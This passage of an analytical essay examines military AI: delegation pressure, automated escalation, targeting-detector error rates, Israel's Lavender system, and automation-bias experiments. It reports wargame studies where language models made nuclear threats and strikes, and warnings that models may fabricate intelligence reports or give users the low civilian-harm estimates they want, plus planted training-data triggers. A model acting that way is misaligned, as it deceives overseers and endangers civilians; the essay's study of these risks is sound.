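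Under these rules, a side does better by delegating whenever the speed advantage is greater than the accident risk. If the risk took 4 points from each side instead of 2, both would do better to review, whatever the other did. The pressure to delegate therefore depends on how large commanders believe the advantage and the risk are, and the advantage is much easier to observe. Every exercise shows how much time the software saved, but a rare accident may not occur in any of them. After 100 exercises without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100.

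An agreement to keep people in the process would help both sides, but neither could easily check whether the other was complying, because an attack looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

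Some states may also want to delegate decisions to automated systems because doing so makes a threat more believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because the leader has less opportunity to back down. This loss of control also makes it harder for the leader to stop a mistake.

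The game fits some wars badly. Klare reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran campaign, said AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". If the enemy already can't keep up, deciding even faster brings less advantage, and a few more minutes of review should do little harm. Feldstein argues that a system like Maven takes years of investment in surveillance, data and computing, so few countries will have one soon. Most opponents of the United States therefore can't yet delegate to AI on anything like the same scale.

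Manson says in an interview carried by techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson* (2026) that American planners developed AI partly for a possible conflict with China and expected war eventually to run faster than people could think. They may prove right about some parts of such a war, but an armed force that builds its procedures for it may also use them in other wars where it has plenty of time.

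### When automated systems react to each other

If both sides delegate decisions to automated systems, each system's output can become the other's input. For example, two neighbouring countries might both have automated air defences. A software fault switches one country's radar from searching to tracking. The other country's system classifies this as preparation for an attack and readies its launchers. The first system detects the launchers and starts jamming, which the second classifies as hostile. Each response might be reasonable if the action before it had been deliberate.

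Whether a military exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. If every response is 1.5 times as severe as the last, ten responses multiply the severity by 1.5^10, or about 58. If every response is 0.8 times as severe, the exchange fades to about a tenth of its original level. Speed doesn't alter either result, but it does affect how long anyone has to intervene. Ten responses take 20 seconds at two seconds each, but five hours if people consider each one for half an hour, which is long enough for someone to telephone the other side.

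The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A fund company's program began selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace set by recent trading volume and without regard to price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by around 600 points in five minutes. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, prices began to recover, and most of the loss was gone within about half an hour.

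None of the programs needed to malfunction for this to happen, and military systems could interact in a similar way. But the traders' programs all traded in closely linked markets, where a single price affected everyone at once. Military systems are usually less directly connected. Ships and aircraft need time to move, and many automatic defences shoot only at incoming objects, not at the country that launched them. This gives people opportunities to intervene that the traders didn't have.

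In other respects the military case is worse. Exchanges could pause the market and later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Two hostile armed forces have no neutral operator who can pause both their systems, and nobody can cancel a missile strike. Each side also has reasons to hide how its system works, so the two are difficult to test together beforehand. Mackiewicz (2026) warns in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that AI may accelerate crises and reduce opportunities to de-escalate. There is no well-documented case of automated systems escalating a conflict between states by themselves, so the likelihood of such escalation is hard to estimate.

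### Crisis decisions and language models

Crisis decisions normally allow more time, and leaders benefit from it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and several advisers at first leaned towards air strikes on the Soviet missiles, but after days of argument they chose a naval blockade. Payne counts 43 hours of recorded meetings. That time also allowed new intelligence to arrive and the Soviet government to reply, which faster computing could not have replaced.

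Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Language models could still influence those people by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Researchers have therefore been running simulations to find out what models recommend in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of a model play the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 turns. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five showed statistically significant escalation early on. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI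 Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared AI models with teams of national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and they changed when the researchers altered the scenario.

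Payne's study gave the models more room to develop a strategy. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident.

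In 95 percent of the games, both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals. Eight of the available actions were concessions, but no model chose one, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level was 900 in those games, compared with 175, roughly nuclear posturing, in games without one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game it played with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without.

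These percentages come from small numbers, apparently one appearance in six and eight in eight. The deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario. The deadline was a final turn and didn't reduce the time available to compute. GPT-5.2 escalated when it was about to lose and had no later chance to recover, which is a different problem from having to think quickly. The rules also gave every game a winner, which may have discouraged concessions that a real government would consider.

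All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme action. A small error can therefore matter much more when both sides are close to all-out war than at the start of a crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on a much larger scale. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and varying the countries and wording turned these into 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose no escalation, a conventional or nuclear threat, or conventional or nuclear force. The share of nuclear choices ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats rather than attacks.

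The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on about a third, no answer appeared more than three times. Seven of the eight models made nuclear choices most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear choices for three models.

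If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20 percent of its answers to a question, and five officers each ask it once, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will get that recommendation (1 − 0.8^5). That officer may think the analysis strongly supports a threat, unless the staff compare their answers or ask the model again.

A simulation can show that a model's advice changes with the wording, the country or chance, and it can reveal unexpected behaviour, but it can't show how likely a war is. Jensen and colleagues deliberately provided no correct answers, since a strategist might sometimes recommend a nuclear threat. The models faced no objections from generals and no real consequences, and may have responded as if the exercise were a game. Companies have since released newer models, so the exact rates may no longer apply. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* usefully addresses the lack of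 a human comparison by using multi-round exercises originally designed to train people.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also required its models to justify each action, so researchers can compare both the models' choices and their arguments with people's.

### Spending the time that AI saves

Faster analysis could also give people longer to think. Suppose a commander has an hour to decide on a strike, and the staff need 45 minutes to collect the evidence and prepare options. That leaves 15 minutes for judgement. If software cuts the preparation to five minutes, the commander has 55. But if headquarters responds by shortening the whole process to 15 minutes, the commander has only ten, less than without the software.

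Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco believe that AI can speed up staff work while maintaining quality and human judgement. Their proposals for air planning show that there is time to save. If software cut the preparation of a plan from three days to one, an air force could use the other two days to question doubtful targets, or it could start the next plan two days earlier. They hope that a shorter cycle would make air power more responsive, which is a good reason to use some of the saved time to start the next plan sooner, particularly when troops need help.

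Public statements about the Iran campaign emphasise speed. Cooper promised that people would always make the final decisions, but also praised AI for doing in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Manson, who has interviewed many of the people involved, thinks the ability to verify and cross-check is eroding. Neither measures how commanders used the time they saved.

To protect that time, a commander could set a minimum review time, t, and calculate the most targets a staff can handle as N = cT/t. Ten reviewers working around the clock, with at least 30 minutes for each target, could review 480 a day. If the software nominated 5,000, the other 4,520 would have to wait unless the commander found more reviewers or openly accepted a lower standard for some of them.

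## Why can an error go unseen?

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer can notice that an answer is wrong. Targeting software presents right and wrong answers in the same format, as boxes, map symbols and percentages. An error may come from old or missing data, a wrong label, conditions unlike the training data, enemy deception or details made up by a language model.

### What a wrong answer looks like

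A map symbol can look the same whether the record behind it is a day or ten years old. A new satellite photograph may not show that the record is out of date, because a building often keeps its walls and roof when its use changes. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school in Minab stood inside a military compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

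Missing data is even harder to notice. Some systems estimate how many people are in an area from the phones connected to nearby masts. If a mast has no power, a crowded street may give the same reading as an empty one. Human Rights Watch says in *Gaza* that such tools are too inaccurate for military decisions, especially after the massive damage to Gaza's communications network.

An estimate can also be right on average but wrong in every case. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call, describes Israeli software that estimated how many civilians were in a house. According to unnamed intelligence officers, it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents would get an estimate of five. But families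 tend to leave together, so half the houses might be empty while the others still held ten people each. The estimate would then be correct for the neighbourhood but wrong for every house. One source says that the limit was five civilians per strike for a time. Under that limit, an officer could approve an attack on any of these houses, including those with ten people inside.

The software draws the same box around an object whether its label is right or wrong. If the picture is sharp, an analyst may see at once that the "launcher" is a farm trailer. At long range, a trailer and a launcher may both look like grey rectangles, and the label makes it easier to see the rectangle as a launcher. If the software misses a real launcher, no box appears and the field looks empty.

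Software can also mislabel words. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, says Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and Israeli software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An internal audit also found that some of the Arabic-language systems misunderstood important slang. An officer who reads only a summary of the calls has no way to notice these errors.

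As with the combine harvester, a detector will still give a score to something that was absent from its training data, such as a vehicle under snow. Developers can add a separate test that warns the user when an image is unlike the training data, but they have to decide how large a difference should trigger the warning, and they have few examples to go on. CSET points out that data about combat is scarce, and that the data armies have is skewed towards places where they happen to have sensors.

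A good decoy can fool a detector that is working exactly as its developers intended. In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden copies of its American HIMARS rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The shape on a drone operator's screen really was that of a launcher. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list less visible methods, such as feeding a system false sensor readings. A fault that an enemy plants in the training data may have no effect in tests and appear only when a particular trigger is present.

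A language model can invent an intelligence report with a plausible date, place and reference number, and only someone who looks for the original will discover that it doesn't exist. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that a model may produce the answers its users want, for example a low estimate of civilian harm when a high one would complicate the mission. Users are especially likely to miss that error because they aren't looking for a reason to doubt the estimate.

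### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose a drone surveys an area that contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. Its detector finds 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 90 military objects and 495 non-military ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15 percent, are right.

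This is the same problem as the false alarms on a computer network. In general,

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of objects that are military, s is the share of those that the detector finds, and f is the share of harmless objects that it flags. Here p is 0.01, s is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Over a tank depot where half the objects are military, p is 0.5 and the same detector's flags are right 95 percent of the time. Developers who test on a collection of pictures that is half tanks could therefore honestly report 95 percent, and a unit that used the detector over farmland would get 15.

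Checking every flag again can catch errors, but it helps less if the second check makes the same mistakes as the first.

| | Military objects left | Harmless objects left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After an independent check of the same quality | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| After a check that repeats the detector's errors | 90 | 495 | 15% |

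An independent check passes 90 percent of the 90 military objects and only 5 percent of the 495 harmless ones, so it loses nine more real targets but removes nearly all the false alarms. A check that repeats the detector's errors removes none of the false alarms, yet anyone reading the record will see that two checks agreed.

Real checks fall somewhere in between. If the second check still finds 90 percent of the military objects but rejects only half of the false alarms, about 25 percent of the remaining flags are right. A second detector trained on the same footage may well mistake the same trailer for a launcher, and so may a person looking at the same blurred picture. A radar return or a patrol's report is more likely to be independent, because whatever fooled the camera probably won't affect it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that combining several machine-assisted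 intelligence reports could, in theory, make analysts' decisions much more accurate. The reports would need different sources of error for this to work.

Analysts will dismiss many of the 495 false alarms at a glance because they are obviously tractors, so real targets should make up much more than 15 percent of the final list. The false alarms that remain are the ones that look most like real targets to both people and software, so looking at the same pictures again is unlikely to remove them.

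### Published accuracy figures

To use the formula, a commander needs to know how many targets a system misses and how many harmless objects it flags, but published figures seldom include both.

Maven's first combat trials began in December 2017, on video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week later its software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

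The 80 and 60 percent figures come from different tests and perhaps different tasks, so the drop doesn't show that the software got worse. The 60 percent figure also doesn't mean that 40 percent of strikes would have hit the wrong target, because a missed tank counts as an error but leads to no attack, and people check the labels before a strike.

These figures are also old. CSIS wrote in spring 2026 that Maven had improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gave no new accuracy figure. The improvement is plausible, given how much image models have improved, but it may be much smaller in snow or smoke than in clear weather.

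### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's Lavender system scores people as possible militants, and another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other sites to attack. The most detailed claims about errors in any targeting software concern Lavender, and the Israeli military disputes them.

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets in the war in Gaza. They said the Lavender software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the officers said, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

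If the 90 percent accuracy rate held for everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were there by mistake. A sample of 400 would leave a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the number could be anywhere from roughly 2,600 to 4,800. Sampling error is less of a problem than later changes to the threshold. One officer said the army lowered the score needed for an attack on days when it ran short of targets. Suppose a high threshold marks 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are militants. Lowering it adds another 10,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 6,000 are militants. The list is now right 75 percent of the time, and the number of mistakes has risen from 1,000 to 5,000. Unless somebody takes a new sample, officers will go on believing the list is 90 percent accurate.

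The 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as a correct answer. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. If the people who checked the sample used an equally broad definition, they may have counted a police officer as a correct answer.

One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was a man. This check is independent of the Lavender software, but it doesn't test whether the man is a militant. The same officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. If 80 of every 100 wrongly marked people were men, the check would catch 20 mistakes and miss 80.

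The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target. It also said it doesn't use an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. This denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. According to Abraham, the officer described a system that detected "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said people made the final decisions.

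In later Washington Post reporting, carried by the NZ Herald, sources also described Lavender's scores, but said that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. The army had normally required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Senior commanders often couldn't tell whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and one former official doubted that the people writing the reports always knew either.

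The dispute revived in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the Israeli military's abbreviation for collateral damage. The film draws on testimony from 24 anonymous insiders, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports the military's reply that AI has never selected targets independently and that intelligence officers usually see only the early stages of planning a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* adds that even the 2024 investigation described an examination of collateral damage before each bombing. It argues that the real dispute is over how much civilian harm commanders accepted and how reliable the estimates were.

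The military has a point that an intelligence officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may not know what a lawyer or an air force planner later did with it. But later stages would catch a mistaken identity only if someone rechecked who the person was, and an estimate of collateral damage deals with the people around the target. The officers' accounts also conflict. Some said the army approved the lists about two weeks into the war, while another said mass bombing of junior militants had stopped after the first week or two.

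It seems fairly well established that Lavender scored people and that some units checked its output very lightly. It's much less clear how common the 20-second check was or how many people died because of a wrong score. The 90 percent accuracy figure comes from unnamed officers, and neither of the military's statements contains another figure. Abraham's sources give no comparable error rate for the Gospel.

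### Why the outcome doesn't correct the system

A targeting staff often doesn't find out whether it identified a target correctly, because the attack destroys the evidence. After a missile has hit a vehicle, it may be impossible to tell from the air whether the wreck was a launcher or a fuel tanker, since a fire afterwards is consistent with both.

Armed forces assess damage after attacks, but they mostly check whether the strike achieved its aim. If the aim was to destroy a building and the building is gone, the strike counts as a success, whoever was inside. According to Abraham's sources, Israel had previously checked whether a targeted person had died and how many civilians had been killed, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. They said the army dropped this step for junior militants in the recent war to save time, and that officers learned from the air force whether the bomb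 had hit the building, then moved on to the next target.

The Israeli military denies ignoring the aftermath of its strikes. Ben Kimon reports its statement that assessments of strikes have led to reviews of "hundreds of incidents". Those reviews do provide feedback, but the campaign was very large. According to Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Israel said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. If the army reviewed 900 incidents over the whole war, they would equal 6 percent of the targets from those 35 days. The army may have looked at every strike and reviewed only the suspicious ones, but then the feedback depends on someone's judgment of which strikes were suspicious.

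Bad feedback can make a system worse. Suppose 100 strikes hit 85 launchers and 15 tankers, but the damage reports list 100 destroyed launchers. If developers add those images to the training data, the next version will learn from 15 tankers labeled "launcher". It may then be more confident that the next tanker is a launcher. Russia's strikes on wooden decoy launchers in Ukraine show how inaccurate damage reports can be. An American diplomat told the Washington Post that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent.

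Outsiders often count far more civilian deaths than officials do. The American-led coalition against Islamic State has acknowledged killing about 1,400 civilians in Iraq and Syria since 2014, while Airwars estimates more than 8,000. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, some of which may be wrong or concern another country's aircraft. But visits to the sites suggest that much of the gap comes from official undercounting. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 strike sites in northern Iraq and reported in the New York Times Magazine in 2017 that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

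Israeli officials disputed the Gaza Health Ministry's death toll during the fighting, but Ben Daniel notes that in January 2026 they reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000. Because the ministry doesn't separate civilians from fighters, even an agreed total can't show how often strikes hit the wrong person.

Outsiders may be able to establish who died in a house, as in Somalia, but secrecy prevents them from learning whether software nominated it as a target, what score it had or who checked it. The people with access to those records then don't know who died, so nobody can compare the records with the deaths.

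### The Kabul strike and the human baseline

People make serious targeting errors without AI. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city. The crew and analysts had watched the car for about eight hours and believed its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the car was carrying containers of water. The missile killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

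Public accounts of the strike don't mention AI, but the error is a familiar kind. Intelligence reports had warned of a white Corolla, and Kabul has a great many white Corollas, so a match was weak evidence. The analysts watched for eight hours, but they interpreted each new event in light of the first match, so the extra observations gave no independent check on it. They mistook water being loaded into the car for explosives, and took an explosion after the strike as confirmation that they had been right. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that a child had been visible on the video two minutes before the launch.

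Feedback after the strike also failed at first. Three days later, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after the New York Times published security-camera footage and interviews with Ahmadi's colleagues. Documents the newspaper later obtained through a lawsuit showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes. The error was discovered largely because it happened in a capital city full of journalists and cameras.

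The case was one of many. Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target near about half of the Iraqi strikes that had killed civilians, and they blamed many of these on poor or outdated intelligence. Those strikes predate Maven. Software might have prevented some of them by flagging an old record or marking a child on the video, but it might also have found the match with the Corolla sooner and given it a high score.

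The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools have "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy" of a human-led process. The claim may be right, but it needs a comparison to support it. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports that aircrews sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared. This is to the crews' credit, but it doesn't show whether the software had chosen better targets than analysts would have. The Pentagon's figures of 60 and 84 percent are closer to a real comparison, but they cover only object recognition, which is a small part of choosing what to attack.

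A better test would give the same recorded cases, with the information available at the time, to people alone, software alone and people using the software. The scorers would know the truth from ground investigations, but not which group made each decision. They would count wrong attacks separately from missed targets, since a system can avoid every wrong attack by never recommending an attack. The cases would need to include snow, cities and areas full of decoys, in realistic proportions. The Kabul video would be a good case, but a test made up only of famous mistakes would be unfair to people because it would leave out the strikes they had rightly called off.

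Rates of rare errors are hard to compare in real operations. If one method makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of strikes and another in 1 percent, investigators would need to examine about 2,300 strikes by each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No armed force has published data on anything close to that many strikes. The two sets of strikes would also have to be equally difficult. If commanders use software for radar sites and people for apartment buildings, the software will look safer even if it is no safer on the same targets.

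An average error rate does not capture the risk that one model's fault will recur at every headquarters that uses it. But developers can correct a known fault everywhere with one update, which is impossible with human analysts.

The number of strikes matters as well. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts had produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that one new system produced 100 a day. Analysts who were right 95 percent of the time would have made two or three mistakes a year, while a system that was right 99 percent of the time would have made one a day. Ben Daniel argues that greater precision has led Israel to use force more widely in this way. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that finding targets faster shortens wars and so reduces casualties. Settling that disagreement would require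 a count of the wrong attacks over a whole war as well as the error rate per strike.

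## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces usually respond to critics' concerns about wrong targets by saying that a person approves every strike. That person must reject the software's wrong recommendations to prevent mistakes, and must also accept most of the right ones for the software to be useful.

### Relying too much or too little

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's advice. It leads to errors of commission, such as when an officer approves a strike on a farm trailer because the software labelled it a launcher, and errors of omission, such as when an officer overlooks a real launcher because the software drew no box around it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

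Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the conditions at hand justifies. Suppose an analyst identifies vehicles correctly 80 percent of the time and the software 90 percent, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the software will be right and the analyst wrong about 18 times (0.9 × 0.2), and the analyst will be right and the software wrong about 8 times (0.8 × 0.1). When they disagree, the software is therefore right 69 percent of the time (18 of 26), so an analyst with no other information should accept its answer.

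If snow cuts the software's accuracy to 30 percent and the analyst is still right 80 percent of the time, the software is right in only about 10 percent of their disagreements. An analyst who always follows the software will do well in summer but badly in winter.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, automatic air defences that the two services taught their crews to treat very differently. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, even when the software could do it alone. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said its training relied on "rote drills" at the expense of judgement.

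In 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier.

The Vincennes incident, which people often cite as a case of algorithm aversion, is one only if the crew saw the correct data and disbelieved it. The 2024 paper says that the crew "did not seem to recognize" the information, whereas Kahn and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the crew rejected it. The distinction matters because a crew that misreads a display under stress needs a clearer one, but a crew that disbelieves the display needs better reasons to trust it.

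During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after the system misclassified them as enemy missiles, killing three airmen. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to confirm the engagement, and the person did. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that didn't suit the mission. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto a fully automated system".

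Patriot crews also had very little time, so it is hard to separate automation bias from haste. Neither accident shows how often crews make such mistakes, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew correctly accepts or overrules its equipment.

### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Experiments can measure how often people follow wrong advice, because researchers know the right answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, in each of which they had 7 or 10 seconds to study a partly hidden aircraft.

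After answering, most participants received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomly chose which description each participant saw and whether the advice was right.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in about 20 percent of rounds with an AI adviser. The rate was 25 percent among people with a modest background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot can tell when to check.

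The rates don't show whether people used the advice well, because a change from a wrong answer to a right one counts the same as the reverse. Few participants also scored near the top of the scale for AI background. The average was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a little knowledge of AI increases reliance on it than that experts rely on it the right amount.

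In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. For the main comparison, they counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
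| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated for rounds with wrong AI advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to match right AI advice, share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The rates in the third row are about twice those in the second because they cover only the rounds in which the AI advice was wrong, roughly half the total. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), which is about 8 percent of the roughly 258 rounds with wrong advice. The estimates in the third row come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Their margins of error are fairly wide, at 4 to 12 percent for cadets and 15 to 21 percent for civilians.

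Even the higher figures understate how many of the machine's mistakes the reviewers missed, because the researchers didn't count it as automation bias when a participant's first answer was already wrong and the machine's wrong advice matched it. If cadets were right 77 percent of the time in the test rounds, as they were in practice, then in rounds with wrong advice they would have started with the wrong answer 23 percent of the time and switched to it another 8 percent, missing about 31 percent of the machine's mistakes. The civilians would have missed about 66 percent. The test rounds were harder than practice, so the true shares may be higher.

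### How far to trust the cadet study

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably a poor measure of distrust. Kahn and colleagues recorded aversion when the AI was right and the participant didn't change to its answer, but someone who had already given the right answer had no reason to change it. According to the paper, they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, yet the reported total of 516 is close to the number of all easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). They also recorded aversion in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI was right, or nearly nine-tenths. Cadets who scored 77 percent in practice are unlikely to have started with the wrong answer that often, so the count seems to include many rounds in which they and the AI agreed from the start.

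Some real refusals may also have been sensible. The AI was wrong about half the time, so participants who were more accurate than the AI did best by ignoring it, although nobody had told them how often it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians is sounder, but their training may not be the reason. The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than a coin toss, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public exposure to AI. West Point selects its students, so its cadets might have been harder to mislead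 before they arrived.

The experiment didn't measure errors of omission. Participants couldn't revise their answer in rounds without advice, so the researchers couldn't find out whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no advice.

The participants could also compare the picture with a guide, but an officer reviewing one of Lavender's risk scores may have nothing to compare it with. The cadets' lower error rate might not carry over to that job, since even a sceptical officer needs some evidence to reject a name.

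### Experiments closer to combat

Officer cadets in an Australian experiment seem to have almost entirely ignored labels like those of object-recognition software. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, 2024) asked 81 cadets to protect a patrol with a simulated remote-controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera. The cadets were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect ones.

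Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. Correct labels could have helped, because in one set of clips the cadets made the wrong decision considerably more often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led them to disregard every label. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

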